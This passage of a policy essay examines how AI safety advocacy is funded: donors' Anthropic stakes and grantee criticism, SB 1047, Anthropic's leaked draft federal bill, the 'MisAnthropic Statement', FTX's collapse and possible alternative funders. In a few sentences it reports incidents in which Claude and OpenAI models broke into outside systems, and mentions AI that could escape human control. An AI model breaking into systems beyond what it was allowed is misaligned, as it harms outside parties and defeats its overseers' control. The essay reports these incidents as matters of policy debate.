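The same reader questioned the inclusion of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, recalling that the center had for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. But Open Philanthropy had funded the center in the past.

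These errors don't show that the other examples were wrong, but they weaken the list. Piper and Samuel could criticise AI companies without worrying about Open Philanthropy, and the reader had the impression that Future Perfect valued that independence. Including Piper and Samuel made groups that depended on Open Philanthropy look more outspoken than they were.

Muehlhauser called the list a "convenience sample", meaning that his colleague had gathered examples that were easy to find. It can show that some grantees criticised AI companies, but not how many stayed quiet. Criticism of AI companies in general also does not show that grantees were willing to criticise Anthropic.

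### Laws that Anthropic wanted weakened

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, gives better evidence. Groups that Tallinn supports campaigned for a stricter law than Anthropic, in which he had invested, wanted. Two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, receive his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the bill, in particular by removing the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. After legislators amended it, Dario Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

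Tallinn's published priorities also suggest that his stake in Anthropic has not softened his criticism. They include speed limits and compulsory off-switches, which would restrict Anthropic as much as its competitors. The critic who debated him thought these proposals were too soft, and so complicated that AI companies could go along with them while that was useful and then undermine them. He wanted Tallinn to fund more direct opposition, such as local campaigns against data centres. Tallinn replied that the list of priorities needed updating and passed the criticism on to the people revising it.

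If Tallinn were trying to protect his shares, he could choose much safer grantees. Coefficient, whose founders have given away their Anthropic stake, spends a smaller part of its money on supporting restrictive laws than he does, which is the opposite of what simple financial self-interest would predict.

### The leaked draft bill of October 2026

The clearest test so far has been Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law. The company had shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

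Both bills required outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft also made it difficult to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

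Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. It went further, with a provision meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research.

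Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft AI safety bill put proposals it had been making for months into legal language. In his reply in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft left out newer ideas because Anthropic was still working out how to write them as law. He accepted that the language on state laws was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described the promise as a response to safety advocates' anger.

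Calvin's criticism is especially useful evidence because Encode receives money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round. Encode still publicly criticized Anthropic within days of the leak, over a law that could affect the company's value.

Calvin then published a longer list of complaints. He objected to Anthropic's $500 billion of deals for computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show its models were safe enough. He also criticised a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a faulty set-up, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation.

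*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Dario Amodei's long reply. Amodei thanked Calvin for his work and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He admitted some mistakes but described several items on the list as ordinary business, and argued that the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed them. His examples included strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger than the version that passed.

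Amodei's friendly reply suggests that Anthropic's critics have little to fear from its chief executive. It is weaker evidence about donors, because a grantee would worry mainly about whoever decides on its next grant.

### The statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

The criticism grew sharper the following month. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company had warned could escape human control. They also said it had quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

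The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*, says it led the effort, while its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" a coalition. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the newsletter.

The center has received millions of dollars from donors with ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave it about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. SFF recommended about $3.5 million, mostly Tallinn's money, for the center and its Action Fund in 2024 and 2025. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had also sat on the center's board. His investment did not stop the center from organizing this attack.

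Several signers also lead organisations with money from donors who have invested in Anthropic:

| Signer | Organisation | Tie to a donor with an Anthropic investment |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient, its only funder at first |
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1.61 million recommended through SFF in 2025 |
| Max Tegmark | FLI | Tallinn is a co-founder, though FLI has its own endowment |
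| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Part of Omidyar Network's $30 million for generative AI in 2023 |

Irving's signature is the most striking because Resolution, where he is chief scientist, depends on Coefficient about as much as any group can, and the statement could embarrass Coefficient's founders and some of its likely future donors. He may have felt safer because Coefficient had already awarded the grant. A small group waiting for a renewal would be taking a bigger risk. People can also sign, in a personal capacity, statements that their organisations would not issue.

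Tallinn talked to Soares in 2021 about whether to invest in the company, then invested, and later supported Soares's institute through SFF. Soares still publicly condemned the company five years after that conversation.

Not all the signers were worried about safety in the same way. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and Guillaume Verdon, who argues online for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, runs one AI company and co-founded another, Elon Musk's xAI. A stake in a rival can sharpen criticism just as a stake in Anthropic can soften it, so not every signature can be treated as disinterested.

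### A public break with former allies

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted people who work on AI safety among its closest allies for most of its five years. Most of its early employees came from that field, and many of them were effective altruists, like many of Coefficient's grantees. In the months before the IPO, some well-known figures in the field openly turned against the company.

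Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

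An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was still trying to prove that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. Its founders have long defended the company with this argument, and many people in the safety field once found it convincing.

The timing of the break counts against the idea that donors' shares were the main reason for the earlier friendliness. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in 2021, and by November 2026 Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion. If grantees mainly feared harming their donors' investments, they should have been quietest when those investments were worth the most. Instead, the criticism grew after Anthropic dropped safety commitments, its models broke into outside systems, and its draft bill leaked. This fits better with critics who had liked Anthropic because they shared its stated aims, and who changed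 their minds when they thought it was abandoning those aims.

The evidence is less reassuring about the years before 2026. Critics could reasonably ask why so many safety advocates trusted a company that was racing to build the technology they feared. Friendship and shared beliefs probably explain much of that trust, but donors' money may have made it easier to maintain. Adler and Coxon came to their criticism from jobs at AI companies, so their cases are weak evidence about the pressures on a non-profit applying for a grant.

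### Counting the critics who stayed quiet

Public criticism is easy to find, but a decision not to criticise usually leaves no record. Suppose 100 groups depend on donors with a stake in Anthropic, and ten of them attack the company. If only those ten thought it deserved to be attacked, no group has held back because of the donors' stakes. If 50 thought so, 40 have kept quiet, but a list of public critics would look the same.

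Even widespread silence would not prove that donors caused it. A research group may need early access to Anthropic's models, and a policy analyst may hope to work there. Others sincerely believe that Anthropic is better than its rivals and that attacking it would help those rivals. Donors can also affect the balance of criticism without changing anyone's behaviour, by funding groups that were already friendly to AI companies and turning down the harshest critics.

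A better test would compare how the same groups responded to similar conduct by different companies. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into outside systems in 2026. Researchers could measure how quickly and how severely each grantee criticised the two companies, and do the same for groups that take no money from Coefficient or Tallinn. They could also survey grantees anonymously about whether they had ever softened or dropped a criticism, and which donor or company had worried them.

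Such a survey would also show whether people at Coefficient and its grantees agree about the problem. Muehlhauser, who defended the grantees' record in 2024, thought they criticised AI companies too rarely.

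## What happens when a donor leaves or AI shares fall?

In November 2022, AI safety groups lost Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, within days when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, could not pay customers who rushed to withdraw their money. The next wave of donors will be far richer, but most of their wealth is in two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall in AI shares could shrink many advocacy budgets at once.

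### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the part of Bankman-Fried's philanthropy that supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. It opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or made plans based on those commitments.

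Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could not simply take over FTX's grantmaking. It invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding, but paused most new grants for work on long-term risks while it reassessed its budget. Its own donors had also lost money, because shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. That year it allocated $350 million to the charities GiveWell recommends, after tentatively planning $500 million. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares had fallen together, so having two donors from different industries protected grantees less than they might have expected.

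FTX's collapse mostly hurt research and training, since AI policy advocacy was still a very small field. But it did affect the Center for AI Safety, which later became important in advocacy and had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court to let them demand records of those payments.

The managers of the bankrupt FTX were looking for money to return to its customers and other creditors. US bankruptcy law lets them reclaim, or "claw back", payments the company made in the two years before it filed, if it was already insolvent and received nothing of similar value in exchange. A gift easily meets the second condition, and the charity need not have known that anything was wrong. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received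 from FTX in 2022. A smaller group that has already spent such a grant on salaries might have to raise new money to repay it.

FTX's managers sold a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic for $884 million in 2024, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's profile of the company's finances. Even a 2% stake would have been worth about $30 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Bankman-Fried had made a very good AI investment, but none of the gains went to AI safety groups because his main business failed first.

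A donor can also leave by choice. Good Ventures dropped several causes in 2024, including wild animal welfare. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity in that field, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

Many AI groups have not had the chance to apply that lesson. Suppose a group spends $3 million a year, gets 80% of that money from one donor, and has six months' spending in reserve. If the donor leaves, the group will be short $2.4 million a year, and its $1.5 million reserve will last seven and a half months. A large funder can take months to investigate a grant, so the group would have time to approach only a few new funders before it had to lay people off.

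### The new money from Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its staff and the company itself have each promised shares to good causes. The OpenAI Foundation already owns a similar fortune in OpenAI shares. The amounts below are approximate, and the staff figure is what remains after subtracting the founders' pledge and the company's fund from Anthropic's own total:

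| Source | Approximate value | Who chooses the grants? | Could it pay for lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Seven founders | Yes, if they give up the tax deduction |
| Anthropic staff gifts and company match | $110 billion | Individual employees | Probably only within a charity's limits |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (planned) | $75 billion | Anthropic | No |
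| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | The foundation | Only within a charity's limits |

The founders have pledged 80% of their shares. If the pledged shares are worth $112 billion, the founders own $140 billion in all, an average of $20 billion each. The pledge would then cover more than 270 years of spending on AI safety and related risks at Coefficient's 2025 rate. But the founders may not give away everything they have pledged. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

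Anthropic matches shares that its employees donate, at three to one for people hired by 2024, so an early employee who gives $1 million of shares directs $4 million to charity. About half the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* by the Axios journalist Olson (2026).

Anthropic makes its matching contribution in a separate class of stock, so the match takes little cash but reduces other shareholders' stakes. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the accounts Anthropic showed investors before the listing included a non-cash expense for this giving.

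The third promise is the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2%. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could increase the fund's stake to 7% and more than double its value, from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

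Anthropic says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. The fund might instead make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic's main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Advocates could perhaps get grants for research or lawsuits, but Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which will be an LLC, so a group that wanted to sue the company or press regulators for rules it opposed would be asking Anthropic for the money.

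ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates the fund, the founders' pledge and the staff programme will together devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. Those shares were worth about $300 billion when trading began.

The money held by Anthropic's founders and employees matters most for AI advocacy. Many people control it, and they can disagree with their employer, as some OpenAI staff did when they gave to candidates who favoured regulation. Still, most of these donors will own Anthropic shares for years, which raises the same conflicts of interest as Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments.

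### What has the OpenAI Foundation funded?

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. But OpenAI said in March 2026 that investors had valued it at $852 billion (Ruwitch 2026). If the foundation still owns 26%, its stake is worth about $220 billion at that valuation.

The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, TNW reported. One billion dollars is less than half of 1% of its $220 billion in assets. In the Asterisk debate, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the foundation was still technically a public charity but that he suspected it would eventually become a private foundation. Private foundations must normally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, or about $11 billion on assets of that size.

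The OpenAI Foundation's best-documented grants have little to do with AI policy. It gave $50 million to community groups in October 2026, following an initial fund of the same size in 2025. The foundation says the latest recipients are in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and work in community services, the arts or local journalism. They include a legal aid office in Bakersfield that is testing AI for client intake and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

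One recipient, the news site Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search. That could help residents follow a bill on AI, but it is not advocacy. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients could lawfully spend some of the money on policy work, although the foundation did not choose them for that purpose.

The foundation's "AI resilience" grants could include some policy research or advocacy, but it had not listed the grants by November. It has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. The foundation may well become a very large donor but not an important funder of advocacy.

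### How much could all this add up to?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In an essay published in May 2026, she put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, the result would be:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so this would increase giving by roughly 6%. It would also be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. At the IPO price and OpenAI's March valuation, the same three sources are now worth more than $440 billion, and 10% of that is about $44 billion.

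Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", but he warned that the estimate depends on the value of two potentially volatile companies. The political theorist Rob Reich was more doubtful about the rate. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people had typically given away 1% or 1.5% a year.

Those rates apply to everything a donor owns, while Ransohoff's 10% applies only to money intended for charity. The founders' pledge makes it possible to apply each rate to the right amount. If they gave at the same rate as earlier rich donors, they would give 1% to 1.5% of their $140 billion, or $1.4–2.1 billion a year. If they gave 10% of the $112 billion they have pledged, they would give $11.2 billion.

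Applying Reich's rates to Ransohoff's whole $370 billion is cruder, but it shows how much depends on the payout. This table also includes the 5% that private foundations pay, and shows what happens if the assets double or lose 80% of their value:

| Charitable assets | 10% a year | 5% a year | 1.5% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $740 billion (values double) | $74bn | $37bn | $11.1bn | $7.4bn |
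| $370 billion (Ransohoff's estimate) | $37bn | $18.5bn | $5.6bn | $3.7bn |
| $74 billion (values fall by 80%) | $7.4bn | $3.7bn | $1.1bn | $0.7bn |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest. Ransohoff noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if values doubled and donors paid out faster than 10%.

Nobody knows what share of the money would go to AI policy advocacy. If it were 1%, advocates would receive $370 million a year at Ransohoff's estimate. With the same share but a payout of only 1%, they would receive $37 million, still slightly more than the rough estimate of $34 million for Coefficient's advocacy grants in 2025. Advocacy budgets are so small compared with these fortunes that even slow and ungenerous donors could double them. But if AI shares fell 80% and the payout were 1%, the new money would add only about $7 million.

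A much smaller fall would still cost a great deal. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a third less than when trading began, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion:

$112 billion × (1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ $75 billion

The $37 billion difference is as much as Ransohoff expected all these donors together to give in a year. (The $75 billion figure is slightly too low if the $1.5 trillion valuation includes a rise above the IPO price.) Such a fall is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion as recently as May 2026, according to Ruwitch.

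### Why the money may take years to arrive

When a company lists its shares, its staff and early investors usually have to wait several months before they can sell. This lock-up prevents a large number of sales at once from pushing down the price. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of their gifts will depend on the share price then, rather than on the first day of trading.

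Many of them will probably then use donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The law sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity. Reich called the accounts "a scandal" in the Asterisk debate. He pointed out that the organisations that run them earn fees on the money they hold and so have a reason to keep it invested.

Berger was less worried because he believed donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than most private foundations. Reich accepted that industry reports give averages of 15% to 20%, but said these do not show how much each account pays out. The average would be 20% even if half the money were in accounts that paid out nothing and the other half in accounts that paid out 40%. Reich thought young AI employees were especially likely to leave money in an account while they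 worked out what to support.

These accounts can also protect charitable money. If the fund sells the donated shares soon after receiving them and diversifies, a later fall in Anthropic's price does little harm. A founder who keeps the shares to give away in ten years has no such protection. For an advocacy group, the safest gift is cash it has already received.

Even donors who want to move quickly may struggle to. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that there are too few grantmakers, so much of the new AI safety money could take years to spend. The adviser's main funder, Coefficient, is expanding its own grantmaking and would benefit if readers became grantmakers. But Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches donors with scientific projects, made a similar point to Pollard.

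One good reason to expect these donors to give faster than earlier ones is that many of them think AI will transform the world within a decade or so. Reich noted that someone who believes this should spend heavily beforehand, both to prevent a catastrophe and because charity may have less to do in a much richer world. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that people who work in AI are already giving. But Nash has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells them accounts, and money put into an account still has to be given away.

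### When advocacy budgets follow AI share prices

As more donors hold AI shares, the budget for watching AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with those companies' value. TNW argues that this is backwards because if AI shares fall sharply, there will be less money to examine AI systems just when the case for doing so is stronger.

By contrast, Tallinn defends his own investments on the grounds that he expects AI shares to be worth most when his giving is most needed. Investors sometimes call this mission hedging, which means buying assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse.

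An example shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest, and rapid AI progress and a crash are equally likely. If the donor buys AI shares, they would be worth $200 million after rapid progress or $20 million after a crash. A broader portfolio would be worth $110 million in either case, which is also the average outcome for the AI shares.

If each dollar of advocacy does three times as much good during rapid progress, AI shares are the better choice. They score 620 across the two futures (3 × 200 + 20), against 440 for the broader portfolio (3 × 110 + 110). But if each dollar does three times as much good after a crash, the broader portfolio is better, because it still scores 440 while AI shares score 260 (200 + 3 × 20).

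The example makes AI shares look a little better than they are, since the two-hundredth million probably does less good than the twentieth. It also leaves out the cost of closing an organisation and rebuilding it later. A group that lays off its lawyers in a bad year may not be able to hire them back when funding recovers.

Which argument is right depends largely on why the shares fall. If AI stops improving, a catastrophe becomes less likely and safety groups can manage with less money. Accountability groups would still have plenty to do, because landlords, employers and police forces would keep using the systems they already have.

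But AI shares could also fall while the technology keeps improving. Cheap rival models might force the leading companies to cut their prices, for example, and a company short of money might spend less on safety. An accident could also lower share prices, and persuade legislators to write new rules within weeks. In both cases, advocates would be badly needed while their donors had less to give.

Tallinn's argument therefore works best when slower progress causes the crash, and TNW's works better for most other crashes. Advocacy also takes longer than many market swings. For example, the sponsors of SB 53 needed money throughout the year after SB 1047's veto, regardless of how AI shares performed.

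Before a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026, Manifund founder Austin Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). About five people with relevant knowledge commented on his questions. One, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low". The estimate from Anthropic's own model, Claude, was 10%, and the commenter would have guessed higher if anything.

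If the chance of a crash is 10%, the expected loss is only 8%, but that figure is not much use to an advocacy group. Most likely, there is no crash and the group can grow. However, there is a one in ten chance that its donors lose most of their money, and a group that had doubled its staff by then would have to make the largest cuts.

Chen also suspected that two existing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, are both heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz has given up his Anthropic stake, but Facebook's parent company is a major AI developer. A fall in AI shares could therefore hit both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donors at once.

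One commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since money for AI safety might be worth far less if the companies had crashed. Another had heard Anthropic employees say that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but did not know whether that was true. If it is, the older foundations that support accountability groups would suffer too. The Ford Foundation's stake in Anthropic is tiny, but a broad stock market fall could still force it to cut its grants.

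## Could anyone else pay?

Coefficient Giving's advocacy grants, narrowly defined, came to perhaps $34 million in 2025. A large union or media company could find that much if it wanted to, but each of the other possible payers has its own reasons for caring about AI, and few would pay for the same work. Most of the amounts below cover many issues besides AI:

| Possible payer | Example | Money | How fast? | What would they want? |
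|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | A political fund of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | $101M spent since 2010 | Months, since dues already come in | Protection for jobs and a say over AI at work |
| Member-funded groups | Public Citizen Foundation | $26.7M revenue in a year | Years to build a membership | Causes that members recognise |
| Protest groups | PauseAI | Mostly volunteers' time | Days for a protest, years for a payroll | A halt to the most advanced AI |
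| Technology workers | Guardrails Alliance | $11.7M by October 2026 | Months | Safety rules and election wins |
| Threatened industries | The New York Times's AI lawsuits | $10.8M in 2024 | Months | Payment for their work |
| Fortunes from outside technology | Frank McCourt | $500M promised to his Project Liberty | One person's decision | People's control of their own data |
| Governments | EU operating grants to environmental groups | About €15M a year | Years | Little or no lobbying |

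### Unions

Unions have largely solved the free-rider problem because members pay dues as a condition of belonging. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. One dollar a year from each would raise almost $15 million for AI policy, without the cost of recruiting new members.

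However, unions have to divide their money between AI and everything else they do. ProPublica's *Aft Solidarity 527* shows that this one political fund of the teachers' union has taken in $110 million and spent $101 million since 2010, or between $6 million and $7 million a year for all its political causes.

Much of what unions want from AI policy is specific to an occupation. PYMNTS reported that the Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, and that Oregon's nurses won a law forbidding AI systems to use the title "nurse". California's legislature passed a union-backed bill to stop employers from letting AI fire people without human oversight, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (Maritime Trades Department, *Federation*). By February 2026, the unions had returned to the legislature with several new proposals (Oxford (2026), *California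 Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules*).

Unions can also get rules without a legislature by bargaining for them. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes a patchwork in which workers with a union contract have a say over AI and others may be on their own. Lauren McFerran, head of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, told Axios that Congress had taken only "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. Her institute supports federal bills on automated management, workplace surveillance, digital copies of performers and civil rights.

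None of those bills is mainly about catastrophic risk, so unions would be a poor replacement for the donors who fund work on it, but they can be allies. The Tech Institute helped lead a 2026 letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was submitted, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

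The unions also disagree among themselves. Hsu and Martin (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that building trades unions are already gaining work from the data centre boom, while others want more protection from AI. Arria (2026) found in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. Mills Rodrigo (2026) says in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the industry.

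Union money is not always separate from technology money, either. Omidyar Network has funded the Tech Institute. The AFT gives to the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, but in 2025 the union also accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI.

### Public Citizen and its lawsuit

Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, is the best American example of a member-funded organisation taking a hard line on AI. On 12 November 2026 it joined the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by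 AI systems and the companies' own warnings that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

Public Citizen's demand is more drastic than those most of Coefficient's grantees make. It would be useful to know whether the group can make it because its money comes from elsewhere.

Public Citizen's *Annual Report* page says that most of its funding comes from individual donors and foundation grants, and that it accepts no money from companies or governments. Public Citizen has two main parts, a charity and a 501(c)(4) group. Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements* show that the charity received $15.2 million in contributions in the year to September 2025, double the year before, and $8.1 million in grants. It spent $17.8 million, including $2.3 million on its litigation group. The accounts don't show how many people gave, so a few large gifts or bequests could explain the increase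 in contributions.

Impala's *Public Citizen Inc* puts the 501(c)(4) group's revenue at $8.4 million in its 2024 filing. Grantable's *Public Citizen Inc* lists $9.9 million in grants to the group from 84 institutions between 2019 and 2025. The largest funder was Democracy Fund Voice, the 501(c)(4) affiliate of the Omidyars' Democracy Fund, which gave $2.25 million. Luminate gave another $301,000. About a quarter of the recorded grant money came from organisations that Pierre Omidyar founded.

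The grants to Public Citizen were spread over several years. Between 2020 and 2024, the two Omidyar funders gave it an average of about $510,000 a year, or 6% of its annual revenue. AI is not the stated purpose of any of its 30 most recent grants. Public Citizen could continue without money from this technology fortune, but few AI safety groups could continue without Coefficient's funding.

Public Citizen took half a century to build its independence, and its members also pay for work on drug safety, energy, trade and campaign finance. It can move some of its lawyers to AI when the subject becomes urgent. Starting a similar organisation for AI alone would be much harder.

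### How many members would replace a $5 million grant?

At $50 a year each, the simple answer is:

$5 million ÷ $50 = 100,000 members

But a group also has to find these people and keep them. Suppose it spends $60 on advertising and mailings to recruit each member and $5 a year per member to keep in touch, and that 30% leave every year. Replacing those who leave costs $18 a year per member (30% of $60). Each $50 therefore leaves $27 for advocacy, and the group needs about 185,000 members to have $5 million to spend. Recruiting them all initially would cost about $11 million.

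The result depends heavily on the cost of recruitment:

| Cost to recruit one member | Left for advocacy from each $50 | Members needed | Cost of recruiting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $37.50 | 133,000 | $3.3M |
| $60 | $27 | 185,000 | $11.1M |
| $100 | $15 | 333,000 | $33.3M |

These costs are assumptions, and a 30% loss is optimistic, since American charities commonly lose more than half of their first-time donors within a year. If half the members left each year, a group that paid $60 for each recruit would need 333,000 members.

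Established groups spend much less to raise each dollar. Public Citizen Foundation spent $1.5 million on fundraising, about 10 cents for every dollar of contributions, although it counted some of its postage and list rental costs as public education instead. It can write to people who have given for years, and some of them leave it money in their wills. A new AI group would have to pay for its first list, and the obvious source for that $11 million is a patron. Most of the citizen groups in Jack Walker's survey also relied on patrons for their start-up money.

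PauseAI takes a cheaper approach by relying largely on volunteers, who organise protests and write to politicians. It began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Volunteers can act within days of an incident without a grantmaker's approval, but they are less able to follow a bill through committee for a year, which usually takes paid staff. If PauseAI wanted ten employees at $100,000 each, it would need 20,000 people to give $50 a year, before any recruitment costs.

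Unpaid opposition may be enough for some campaigns. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Residents can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bills, so they have a reason to vote. An audit standard for AI models is much harder to campaign for this way.

### Technology workers

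Technology workers have raised money faster than any other new funders. The Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology employees, unions and parents, and a target of $15 million (The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026)). Curi reported that, four months later, the alliance had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) group.

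Staff at AI companies have also given to Public First, a rival group of super PACs that supports AI safety. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave its main super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. If the employees' total includes his gift, the other employees gave only about half the money.

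*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails spent $1.2 million on its first general-election advertisements, which opposed three candidates whom the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had supported. Gage reports that all three lost, as did two others Guardrails opposed. Most of the five were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the advertisements may have made little difference. Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

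Gage's figures also show that super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million for the industry's side. But Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's 501(c)(4) group, so an AI company probably supplied much of the safety side's money.

Technology workers' gifts have one advantage over a single patron's because no one person can withdraw them all. But they are less independent of the industry than they look, since many of these donors hold shares in their employers and a crash would cut their giving along with everyone else's. Elections also suit these donors better than policy work does, because an election has a date and a result, while a legislative campaign has to pay staff long after the excitement has passed.

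### Threatened industries and other fortunes

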